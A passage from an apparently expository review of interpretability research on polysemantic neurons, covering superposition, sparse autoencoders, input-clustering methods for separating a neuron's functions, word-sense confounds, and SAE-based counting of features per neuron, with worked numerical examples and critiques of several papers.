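# Polysemantic neurons and the effects of suppressing or amplifying them

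## What a polysemantic neuron is and why networks have them

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that serves several unrelated functions. Researchers have found such neurons in image classifiers and language models. They matter mostly to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network between its input and its output. If every neuron had only one function, researchers could work out a model's computation by labelling its neurons one by one, but polysemantic neurons prevent this. They also complicate attempts to change a model's behaviour by turning a neuron up or down, because the change may affect all of the neuron's functions.

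### One neuron inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore describes the stream at any depth as the token's initial vector plus the sum of all the additions up to that point. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

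A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block works on each token separately. The hidden units of the feed-forward block are the neurons that concern us. For one token, with residual stream h, a neuron first computes a weighted sum of the entries of h, using its input weights w and a constant b. It then applies a nonlinear function σ, for instance the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation:

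a = σ(w · h + b)

Finally, the block multiplies the activation a by a fixed vector v, the neuron's output weights, and adds a·v to the stream. The block's full output is the sum of these products over all its neurons, plus a constant vector. Llama 3 and many other recent models use a gated version, in which the activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of them passed through σ, but the last step is the same.

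Training fixes the neuron's output vector v, so only its activation a changes from token to token. A neuron that is equally active on a text about dice and a text about poetry therefore adds the same vector in both. If its effect differs between the two, the difference must come from the rest of the residual stream and from how later layers process the sum.

Some studies also use "neuron" for a coordinate of the residual stream. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word for coordinates that the architecture singles out. A feed-forward block singles out its hidden units by applying the activation function σ to each one separately. The residual stream has no such special coordinates, because one could rotate them and adjust the weights on either side to compensate without changing what the model computes.

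### Strong activation and causal function

Lawrence Chan's 2024 post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions vision neurons that fire on unrelated clusters of images, such as "poetry" and "dice". Another well-known vision neuron responds to both cats and cars. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, gives the example of a language-model neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Neuroscientists call the phenomenon mixed selectivity, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes.

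Polysemantic neurons seem to be common. Chan cites work on a small language model whose neurons fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. He also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. This is at best indirect evidence of polysemanticity, since an explanation can also fail because it is badly written or because the neuron follows no pattern.

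All of this relies on a weak definition, which calls a neuron polysemantic if it activates strongly on unrelated inputs. Inputs that seem unrelated may still have something in common. The cat-and-car neuron, for example, might represent sleekness. *what are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes checking this by generating many images that strongly activate the neuron and looking for other sleek things, such as snakes or ferrets. Researchers who ran experiments of this kind found only cats and cars. But the check works only for shared properties that somebody thinks of. A comment under Chan's post imagines a unit that tracks entropy. A researcher who had never studied thermodynamics would think it responded to an odd mixture of warm systems and gases that mix.

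A neuron can seem polysemantic only because a word it responds to has more than one meaning. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" in either sense, for example, will seem to have two functions, one financial and one related to rivers. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that shared word forms confound the usual metrics in this way.

The weak definition also makes polysemanticity easy to find. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if its maximum activation is in the top 30% for more than one class of a dataset. For GPT-2 and IMDB, a collection of film reviews sorted into positive and negative, the overlap between the two classes was more than 60%. This is weak evidence for *unrelated* functions, because two random draws of 30% would already share about 30% of their members, and people praise and criticize films in much the same vocabulary. *Feature Superposition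 in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts a more worrying result from Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who found that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction form coherent patterns about as often as those that most strongly activate a trained neuron.

Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a neuron to have large activations on two sets of inputs, each for a distinct concept. Intervening on those activations must also causally influence the model's behaviour associated with both concepts. For example, a neuron that activates strongly for dice and for poetry qualifies only if changing its activation changes how the model handles both.

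A neuron can satisfy the weak definition but not the strict one. For example, it might be active on text about dice while other neurons cancel its contribution, or while no later layer is sensitive to the vector it adds there. Activations alone can't reveal this. The strict definition requires the neuron to affect each behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether amplifying the neuron in a text about dice would also produce poetry.

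### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition: the network stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. A feature, in this sense, is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one property of the input, such as the presence of dice. Two neurons span a plane, and a plane has room for only two directions at right angles. Shi and colleagues work through the case of three features in a plane, at 120° to each other. Let the features be dice, poetry and cats, with these directions:

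- dice: (½, √3/2)
- poetry: (½, −√3/2)
- cats: (−1, 0)

If an image contains the three with strengths d, p and c, the neurons take the values

neuron A = ½d + ½p − c

neuron B = (√3/2)(d − p)

where, to keep things simple, values may be negative. Neuron A goes up for dice and for poetry by the same amount, so it is polysemantic in the weak sense. Neuron B tells the two apart.

A feature's readout is the inner product of the two neuron values with the feature's direction, with any negative result set to zero. If the image shows only dice, with strength 1, then A is ½ and B is √3/2, and the inner products are 1 for dice, −½ for poetry and −½ for cats. Setting the negative numbers to zero makes the readout exactly right. The same is true for poetry alone and for cats alone.

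The readout is wrong when features coincide. If dice and poetry are both present at strength 1, it gives ½ for each. If all three features are present at equal strength, both neurons are at zero, and no decoder could distinguish the image from one containing none of them. The scheme works only if the features are sparse, meaning rarely present. If each appears independently in 1% of images, two or more coincide in about 3 images out of 10,000. A network that instead gave dice and poetry one neuron each and dropped cats would be wrong on 1 image in 100.

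*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) measures this sharing by the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets. For directions of length 1, the fraction is one divided by the sum of the feature's squared inner products with every feature, including itself. In the example, each feature's fraction is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds, and the three fractions add up to two, the number of dimensions available.

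Small networks, at least, do learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Larger layers have far more room, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far results from toy models carry over to real networks.

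### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

If there are more features than neurons, at least one neuron must help represent more than one feature, so superposition among neurons implies polysemanticity. But polysemanticity doesn't imply superposition. For example, if two features each lie along the axis of a different neuron, rotating both directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement. Shi and colleagues explain that polysemanticity depends on the coordinate system, whereas superposition concerns the angles between feature directions, which a rotation doesn't change.

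Because σ acts on each neuron separately, it favours features that align with the neurons. Chan argues that alignment mainly helps on inputs where several features are present together. If features are sparse, these inputs are rare, and noise in training can swamp the incentive to align, leaving features at an angle to the neurons. He also describes computations that call for neurons that mix features. To multiply x by y, a layer can approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtract the second from the first. Some of its neurons will then respond when either x or y is large. Arguably, x + y is the natural feature here, and the researcher is wrong to treat x and y as the features. Chan does not demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and he suspects that superposition accounts for a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers see.

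In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation, in which polysemanticity arises by accident even though the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. They studied a small network that has to reproduce its input. A penalty on the size of the activations pushes the network to represent each feature with few neurons.

Training starts from random weights, so by chance each feature is slightly more correlated with one neuron than with the others. A weight grows at a rate proportional to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights at the same rate regardless of size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until a single neuron represents the feature. If the same neuron starts out most correlated with both dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up representing both.

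Whether a neuron keeps both features depends on the signs of their weights. If the signs are equal, the features interfere and only the larger weight survives. If they are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, so sharing does no harm and persists. With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features, each pair lands on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and half of the colliding pairs have opposite signs, which gives roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096, and experiments over this range agreed with it fairly well.

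The result depends on the simplifying assumption that no training input contains two features at once. If dogs and aeroplanes often appeared together, sharing a neuron would hurt performance and might not last. Unrelated features probably do coincide rarely in real data, though how rarely has to be measured. Lecomte and colleagues present their mechanism as an addition to superposition rather than a replacement, and both may operate in the same model. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained network.

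### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that run across many neurons, one would like a list of the directions. The standard tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. Let x be a vector of activations from some fixed place in the model, such as the output of a feed-forward block or the residual stream after a given layer. The encoder turns x into a much longer vector z:

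z = σ(Ex + b)

Each entry of z is the strength of one candidate feature, and most entries should be zero for any given x. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from z:

x̂ = Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the columns of the matrix D. The column dⱼ is feature j's decoder direction. The SAE multiplies dⱼ by zⱼ and adds the result to its reconstruction. Many SAEs also add a constant vector.

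In the basic version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The squared distance penalizes poor reconstruction, and the term weighted by λ penalizes the use of many features. Training could shrink the λ term without using fewer features by making all the strengths tiny and all the decoder directions long, so researchers usually fix the length of each column of D at 1. To find out what a feature stands for, they collect the inputs on which it is most active and have a language model describe what those inputs share. Each entry of a feature's decoder direction shows how heavily the feature weighs on one coordinate of x. Researchers can therefore start from a single coordinate, list the features that weigh on it, and merge those with similar descriptions into feature clusters.

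The resulting features may not be the model's own. An SAE can split one feature of the model into several. It can also recover interpretable features where there is no superposition, as Barez and colleagues note, so finding them doesn't prove the superposition hypothesis. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Even a feature with a good description may be one the model never uses, and testing this requires an intervention.

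The dice and poetry example shows what an intervention on a shared neuron might do. Suppose the image shows only dice, and someone multiplies neuron A's value by a scale factor s before the readout. The inner products become (s + 3)/4 for dice and (s − 3)/4 for poetry. Removing the neuron's contribution (s = 0) weakens dice by a quarter. Doubling it strengthens dice by a quarter and leaves poetry at zero. Poetry rises above zero only when s exceeds 3, even though the image contains none. With two neurons and a known readout, the effect depends on which function is already active and on the size of s. A language model has thousands of neurons in each layer, and later layers can amplify the altered neuron's contribution, cancel it or leave it unused. If a neuron in such a model has several functions, does changing its activation move the outputs toward all of them, one, or none?

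## Separating a neuron's functions by clustering the inputs that activate it

To test whether changing a neuron's activation affects all of its functions, researchers need a list of those functions. The most direct way to make one is to collect the inputs that activate the neuron most and sort them into groups. If half of the inputs are about dice and the other half are about poetry, dice and poetry are the neuron's two candidate functions. A person can sort the inputs by eye for a few neurons, but not for the hundreds of thousands in a language model.

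Most automated methods follow the same steps. The researcher runs many texts or images through the model and keeps the ones that activate the neuron most. A program turns each of these into a vector, so that similar inputs get similar vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups the vectors into input clusters. A person or a language model names each cluster. The researcher then tests the names. If a cluster is named "dice", for instance, the researcher can write new texts about dice and measure whether they activate the neuron.

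The last step is needed because a name can fit every input in a cluster and still be wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes two common failures. A name is too generic if it covers inputs that don't activate the neuron, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds only to dogs. It is too specific if it leaves out inputs that do activate the neuron, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The inputs that activate the neuron most strongly can't reveal the first failure, since every dog in the cluster is also an animal.

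There may also be no single correct number of clusters. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which has one function if we think in terms of mammals and two if we think in terms of species. A clustering algorithm's result depends on a parameter, usually the number of clusters or the distance at which it stops merging them. The description of a neuron also depends on the vocabulary used to label its clusters. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) names each cluster of image patches by its best-matching concepts, and describes one vision neuron with labels such as "Short Dense Coat", where older methods may give only "Dog".

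### Multiplying the input by the neuron's weights

The choice of vector matters most. An obvious candidate is the vector h that the neuron receives from the residual stream. But h contains whatever the model has computed about a token and its context, and most of this may be irrelevant to the neuron. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, instead multiplies each entry of h by the neuron's input weight for that entry:

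e = (w₁h₁, w₂h₂, w₃h₃, …)

Foote calls e the neuron embedding of the input. Its entries add up to w · h, and the neuron then adds its constant b and applies σ to get the activation. Each entry of e shows how much one component of h contributes to the sum, and these contributions can differ between two inputs even when the sums are equal.

Suppose the stream has four entries, which stand for dice, poetry, news style and chat style. The neuron's input weights are (1, 1, 0, 0), so it responds to dice and poetry and ignores style. Take three texts:

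- dice in a news report: h = (2, 0, 3, 0), e = (2, 0, 0, 0)
- poetry in a news report: h = (0, 2, 3, 0), e = (0, 2, 0, 0)
- dice in a chat: h = (2, 0, 0, 3), e = (2, 0, 0, 0)

The weighted sum is 2 for all three, so they can't be distinguished by activation. Foote measures the distance between two vectors as one minus their cosine similarity. With h, the two news reports are 0.31 apart and the two dice texts are 0.69 apart, so clustering would group the texts by style. With e, the distance is 0 between the dice texts and 1 between the news reports.

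The clustering is hierarchical. Every input starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm keeps merging the closest pair until no two clusters are within a distance of 0.5. The researcher therefore doesn't have to choose the number of clusters in advance, and the order of the merges shows which functions are related.

Foote applied this to GPT-2 small, using 10,000 web texts. For each neuron he kept up to 100 texts on which the activation reached at least 75% of its known maximum. One neuron in layer 7 had six clusters, two of which both concerned numbers of events. Another had a common behaviour and a rare one, in a ratio of almost 50 to 1. Someone who read only a few of its strongest examples would probably have called it monosemantic. (Foote's own term for an input cluster is "feature cluster", which here means a group of SAE features.)

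Across all neurons, the median distance within clusters was 0.21 with e and 0.31 with h, and the median distance between clusters was 0.73 with e and 0.63 with h. These differences are weaker evidence for e than they seem, because the two sets of distances come from different spaces, and a representation that discards information can give tighter clusters whether or not it keeps the right information. Foote also reports fewer grouping errors with e, but only anecdotally.

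Another problem is that the residual stream has no special coordinates. Rotating it so that w points along the first axis, and adjusting the rest of the model to match, would make all the neuron's input weights zero except the first. Every neuron embedding would then have a single nonzero entry, and all the strongly activating inputs would fall into one cluster. The clusters therefore depend on the choice of coordinates, which makes no difference to the model's computation. This weakens Foote's argument that the method avoids bringing in outside structure because it uses only the model's own quantities. Training may still give the actual coordinates some meaning, and Foote's examples suggest that it does.

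### Clustering by upstream circuit

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, start from a hypothesis about how a neuron comes to have several functions. They suppose that each function has its own circuit, a set of connected units in earlier layers, and that the circuits meet at the shared neuron. If so, one can sort the neuron's inputs by which earlier units drove it. For each unit i in the layer below, they compute

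Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂A/∂Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the activation of the lower unit and A that of the neuron. The derivative is the rate at which A changes with Aᵢ, so Rᵢ estimates how much unit i contributed.

This is close to Foote's method. If the neuron is a ReLU unit that takes its input directly from the layer below, the derivative is the weight wᵢ whenever the neuron is active, and Rᵢ is wᵢAᵢ. But if the lower units are also neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, their coordinates are not arbitrary and the objection about rotation doesn't apply.

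Dreyer and colleagues studied neurons in the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, a family of image classifiers. For each neuron, they took the 100 images with the highest activations, computed the vector of contributions for each image, and clustered the vectors with k-means, which places k centres, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing. With k = 2, one neuron's images separated into lipstick and boars. Another's separated into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on bird wings, which could equally be counted as a single function.

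Each centre then serves as a "virtual neuron". Computing the contributions for a new image and finding the nearest centre shows which of the neuron's functions is active on that image, which a list of names can't show.

Dreyer and colleagues judged the groups by using CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to measure distances between the image regions that had activated the neuron. Their groups were more uniform than those from an older method, which clusters the activations of the whole layer and is sensitive to everything in the picture. For example, for a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, the older method separated similar landscapes because some contained boats or aeroplanes.

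K-means returns as many clusters as it is told to find, so it will split the inputs even of a neuron with one function. *DUNE* (2026) instead uses HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions without being given their number. It also scales every contribution vector to the same length, so that the clusters reflect which units contributed rather than how strongly. The hypothesis about circuits could still fail, because a dog seen from the front and one seen from the side may activate a "dog" neuron through different units, and two unrelated things may activate a neuron through the same unit if that unit is itself polysemantic.

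### Descriptions written by language models

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, use a separate text-encoding model to produce the vectors for clustering. They studied neurons in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B, among other models. For each neuron, they sampled 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by average activation, encoded them, and divided them into five clusters by k-means. Gemini 1.5 Pro then described what the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster had in common. The neuron's polysemanticity score is the average similarity between the five descriptions, and low similarity indicates unrelated functions. The five descriptions for one GPT-2 XL neuron included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, although OpenAI had listed that neuron as possibly monosemantic.

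The excerpts are up to 512 tokens long, and the encoder has no information about which tokens activated the neuron, so it may group excerpts by their general topic even if the neuron responds to something else in them. The describing model's prompt does mark the strongly activating tokens.

To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten new texts that fit it, and compared the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 unrelated texts. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen new text activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen unrelated one. Chance is 0.5. They also ran two controls, one with clusters of random texts and one with descriptions that belonged to other neurons. For 60 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the results were:

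| Source of the descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own clusters | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Clusters of random texts | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

An older method that writes one description per neuron scored 0.64. Kopf and colleagues emphasize the 0.85, which is the score for the best of five descriptions. Taking the best of five itself raises the score, since even five descriptions of the wrong neurons reach 0.65 this way. The gap between 0.85 and 0.65 shows that at least one of the five is usually informative. But a polysemantic neuron needs at least two informative descriptions, and the five on average score no better than the older method's single description.

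The results for Llama are harder to interpret. The best description scored 0.71, but the average was 0.52, which is almost chance. The five descriptions of a Llama neuron were often nearly as dissimilar as five descriptions picked at random. Kopf and colleagues suggest that Llama's descriptions are more diverse than those of other models. But if most of them don't predict when the neuron is active, we may learn little about the neuron from their diversity.

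Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, cluster explanations instead of inputs. They divide the work among several "agents", language models with different instructions:

1. GPT-4o reads a neuron's strongest inputs and writes broad explanations that keep every plausible pattern.
2. GPT-4o splits these into single conditions, each beginning "This neuron activates when".
3. An embedding model turns the conditions into vectors, HDBSCAN groups them, and the condition nearest the centre of each group represents it.
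4. GPT-4o revises each representative up to five times, with eight candidates per round.

Another model, the simulator, predicts the neuron's activations from a candidate explanation. The candidate's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out texts. Revision raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer Liu and colleagues tested. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508. Some of this gain may come from selecting the highest-scoring candidate, unless the final scores were computed on texts not used in the revisions.

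Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had 4.5 to 5.5 meanings on average, depending on the layer, and neurons in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B had 2.2 to 2.5. These figures cover the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, so they may not hold for typical neurons. They also count distinct explanations, which may describe related functions. For example, one Llama neuron has three explanations for what activates it, each roughly including the one before: the name "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions or events, and the names of populated places in general.

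Another example shows how the pipeline can lose a function. The first explanations of a neuron in layer 5 of Llama included one about calculation and two about code. The final list has six entries, all about programming, such as comment signs, plus signs and unfinished code. It omits calculation, arguably the best candidate for a separate function. Liu and colleagues present this as an example of the pipeline turning noisy explanations into clear ones, but the final list makes the neuron look more finely divided and less polysemantic than the first explanations suggested.

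### The Polysemanticity Index

Clustering algorithms can find groups even in random data, so *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) proposes a measure of whether the inputs that activate a neuron in an image classifier form clearer groups than chance would produce. Gupta and Kumar tested the measure on ResNet-50, treating each channel, a unit that the network applies at every position in the image, as one neuron.

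For each neuron they take the 50 image patches with the highest activations and encode them with CLIP. They then run k-means with 2, 3, 4 and 5 clusters and keep the number with the best average silhouette. The silhouette of a patch compares its mean distance a to the other patches in its cluster with its mean distance b to the patches in the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

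It is close to 1 if the patch sits firmly in its own cluster and negative if it is nearer to another. The index combines three quantities:

- S, geometric separation: the average silhouette, or zero if the average is negative.
- Q, agreement with labels: the normalized mutual information between the clusters and the classes of the images that the patches come from. It is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if they match exactly.
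- D, semantic distinctness: CLIP compares each cluster's average vector with 1,602 short text prompts. D is the gap in similarity between the best and second-best prompt, averaged over the clusters.

Gupta and Kumar calibrate each quantity against 20 randomized versions of the data. If X is the raw score, and μ and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the randomized scores, the calibrated score is

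X̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(X − μ)/(τ + ε)))

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score at the level of chance becomes ½, and one far above it approaches 1. The index is the product

PSI = Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂

It is about ⅛ for a neuron at chance on all three, and it is high only if all three are high.

The randomization shuffles the cluster labels for Q, uses unrelated or shuffled text prompts for D, and applies the same random rotation to all 50 vectors for S. The rotation can't work for S because the silhouette depends only on distances, and rotations preserve all distances, as Gupta and Kumar point out. The rotated patches therefore have the same silhouette for any given clustering, and k-means will find the same clusters, apart from differences caused by its random starting points. So X − μ is zero and Ŝ is ½ for every neuron, and the index reduces to half the product of Q̂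 and D̂, with no contribution from geometry.

The reported results contradict this. According to the paper, Ŝ alone distinguishes real neurons from randomized data with an AUC of 1.000 in the network's last stage, layer4, and 0.960 in layer3, the stage before it. Perhaps the code used a different randomization, or perhaps dividing by a τ of almost zero magnified tiny differences between runs of k-means. Either way, these figures don't show that the patches form real clusters. Neither does the full index's AUC of 0.987 in layer4, because the index includes Ŝ. That leaves the AUCs for Q̂ alone (0.934) and D̂ alone (0.874) as evidence.

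D does not compare the clusters with each other. If CLIP clearly matched two clusters to the same prompt, D would be high even though the neuron had a single function.

The main finding is that neurons in layer4 score higher than those in layer3, which Gupta and Kumar interpret as polysemanticity emerging with depth. But layer4 is the classifier's last stage, so its clusters may match the class labels better because it is closest to them, which would raise Q̂. The ranking of neurons is also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 produces a ranking that correlates only 0.42 with the original, and replacing CLIP's text encoder with another produces values of D that correlate 0.21 with the original values.

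### Swapping image patches

Gupta and Kumar also test whether the clusters contain what actually drives the neuron. They took ten high-scoring neurons in layer4, replaced the patch of an image that activated the neuron most, and measured the change in activation. The replacement was either a patch from the same cluster or one of four controls:

- Same cluster: activation rose by 0.15, relative to the neuron's typical range.
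- The neuron's other cluster: activation fell.
- A patch taken from an unrelated neuron: activation fell.
- A patch from the same cluster, inserted elsewhere in the image: almost no change at the original position.
- A change to some other region of the image: no comparable increase.

The difference between the first condition and each control was statistically significant. This result is better evidence than the clustering alone because it comes from changing the input and observing the neuron.

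But the second result fits poorly with the claim that these neurons are polysemantic. The patches in a neuron's other cluster are also among its 50 strongest, so if the neuron responds to both clusters, inserting one of these patches should keep the activation high. Gupta and Kumar interpret the drop in activation as evidence that the neuron is sensitive to a particular cluster, which is closer to what one would expect of a neuron with one function. The rest of the image may explain the drop, because a unit this late in the network responds to much of the image, and a patch of foliage in a picture of columns may activate it less than foliage in a forest. In that case, however, the patches are only part of what drives the neuron.

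Patch swaps also show only which inputs raise the neuron's activation, not how that activation affects the rest of the network. They therefore don't establish whether the neuron meets the causal condition in Barez and colleagues' strict definition.

### One word with two meanings

The two senses of a word such as "bank" can form separate input clusters even when the neuron responds only to the word. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa estimate how much this matters. They use sentences in which human annotators have marked the sense of each word, and pair them in four ways:

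| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | two financial banks | a financial bank and a river bank |
| **Different word** | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

For each pair, they compare the activations of a layer's neurons at the word in question, mainly by cosine similarity. They did this for 407 nouns and verbs in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In all nine, the same word with different meanings produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning. In the largest, Llama 2 70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

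They summarize the comparison in a ratio:

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both − neither)

Suppose that sharing a word adds L to the overlap, sharing a meaning adds M, and the two effects add up, which their checks support. Then R = (L − M)/(L + M), which is 0 if word and meaning matter equally and 1 if only the word matters. In GPT-2, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Sharing a word therefore adds between six and seven times as much overlap as sharing a meaning in the first layer, and a little less than twice as much in the last.

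Some of this overlap is expected, since the comparison uses the position where the word itself enters the model. R is already 0.71 for GPT-2's initial token vectors, before any layer has acted. The first layer raises it slightly and later layers lower it, so most of the overlap seems to come from the input.

The ratio describes whole layers, so Ait Hou and Hwa also looked at single neurons. They used no information about word senses to select "form detectors", which are neurons that respond reliably to one word and much less to others. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these activated almost equally for both senses of the word, and only 0.1% clearly distinguished them. Neurons that do distinguish senses make up less than 1% of each layer in GPT-2, though ablating them affects one sense more than the other.

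Some neurons flagged as polysemantic appear to be word detectors. About 57% of the input pairs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word, though the figure would be lower for ordinary text because every word in the dataset has at least two meanings. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the usual polysemanticity score for shared words, they reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2's layer 6 and an average of 10.4% across all layers, so most remained flagged. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction considers only the 50 strongest form detectors for each word.

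Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't fully separate word senses. Between 18% and 36% of the SAE features active on these words responded about equally to both senses. Ait Hou and Hwa treat such features as detectors of word form, but not all of them are. One of their examples is active on almost half of all inputs and on 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", so it hardly tracks any particular word.

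The clustering methods should treat the word "bank" differently. An outside encoder, like the one in PRISM, represents what a text is about, so it will tend to put texts about rivers and texts about finance in separate clusters even if the neuron responds only to the word. Neuron embeddings could put both in the same cluster if the neuron's weights are sensitive to the word but not its context. Foote doesn't test this case.

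### What the strongest activations leave out

All of these methods start from strong activations, and a sample of them can miss rare functions. The GPT-2 neuron discussed earlier has two behaviours that occur in a ratio of 50 to 1. If we draw 50 of its strong inputs at random, there is about a 37% chance that none of them shows the rarer behaviour. Even if one does, a single example is hardly enough to form a cluster. Increasing the sample size will not reveal a function that no text in the collection triggers.

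A neuron may also have functions that produce only moderate activations, which Gupta and Kumar concede their index may miss. As a compromise, Foote kept the first 100 texts with activations above 75% of the maximum, rather than the 100 strongest, but this still excludes everything below that threshold.

Kopf and colleagues extended their analysis to weaker activations by applying their method separately to each quarter of a neuron's activation range. For GPT-2 XL, the best description scored 0.85 in the top quarter, 0.74 in each of the middle two and 0.69 in the lowest, where it did about as well as descriptions of random texts. The low scores don't show whether weak activations follow a pattern, because the test measures whether texts that fit a description activate the neuron more than unrelated texts do. Even an accurate description of texts that barely activate the neuron should fail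 that test.

Searching for the inputs with the highest activations also misses those that produce strongly negative ones. In the gated feed-forward blocks of models like Llama 3, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative, and the neuron then subtracts its output weights from the residual stream. Kopf and colleagues considered only positive activations when they described their clusters.

These omissions matter for experiments that change a neuron's activation, because a scale factor multiplies every activation, including weak and negative ones. A neuron at a fifth of its maximum activation still adds a fifth of its largest contribution to the residual stream, and it may do so on far more tokens than reach the maximum. Doubling the neuron's activation doubles these smaller contributions too, whether or not they belong to any of the clusters.

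## Counting the features strongly connected to a neuron

Researchers can use the decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to list the features strongly connected to a neuron, then cluster those features instead of the inputs that activate the neuron. The list can include features that never bring the neuron near its maximum activation, which a sample of the inputs that activate it most would miss.

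Gong, Lai and Song (2025), in *Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions*, count the entries in this list for every neuron to find out whether neurons with more functions have more influence on a model's output. An extended version of the paper, with Evans as a fourth author, appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Signal in the Noise*. Both versions study GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters.

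### From features to a count

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Take a trained SAE with 32,768 features for one place in the model. Gong and colleagues used SAEs from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs and has a page for each of their features.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini read texts that activate each feature and write a short description.
3. Turn each description into a vector with a text-embedding model.
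4. Merge features whose descriptions have similar vectors, by agglomerative clustering with a cosine similarity of 0.4 as the threshold. (The first version of the paper gives 0.5.)
5. For each feature cluster, find the three neurons with which it is most strongly aligned.
6. Drop every connection with a strength below 0.2.
7. For each neuron, count the clusters that remain.

The fourth step is needed because SAEs don't divide concepts at a consistent level of detail. Gong and colleagues compare a neuron for dogs with a neuron for cats and cars. An SAE may have separate features for different dog breeds, but only one feature for cats and one for cars. If we counted features, the dog neuron could easily seem more polysemantic than the other. Merging the breed features into one cluster corrects this. The correction matters more for larger dictionaries, which have more room for splitting, and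 the dictionaries used here are large, with 32,768 features, or 64 times the width of Pythia-70M's residual stream.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the count works. Suppose five features have these strengths on three neurons, with the rest of each direction spread over other neurons:

| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| poodles | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| terriers | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
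| dice | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| sonnets | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| limericks | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

Neuron A has four features with a strength of at least 0.2, and B and C have two each. If we merge poodles with terriers and sonnets with limericks, and define a cluster's strength as the highest among its members, A has three clusters (dogs, dice and poetry), B has only poetry, and C has dogs and dice. Before merging, B and C looked equally polysemantic, although both of B's features were about poems.

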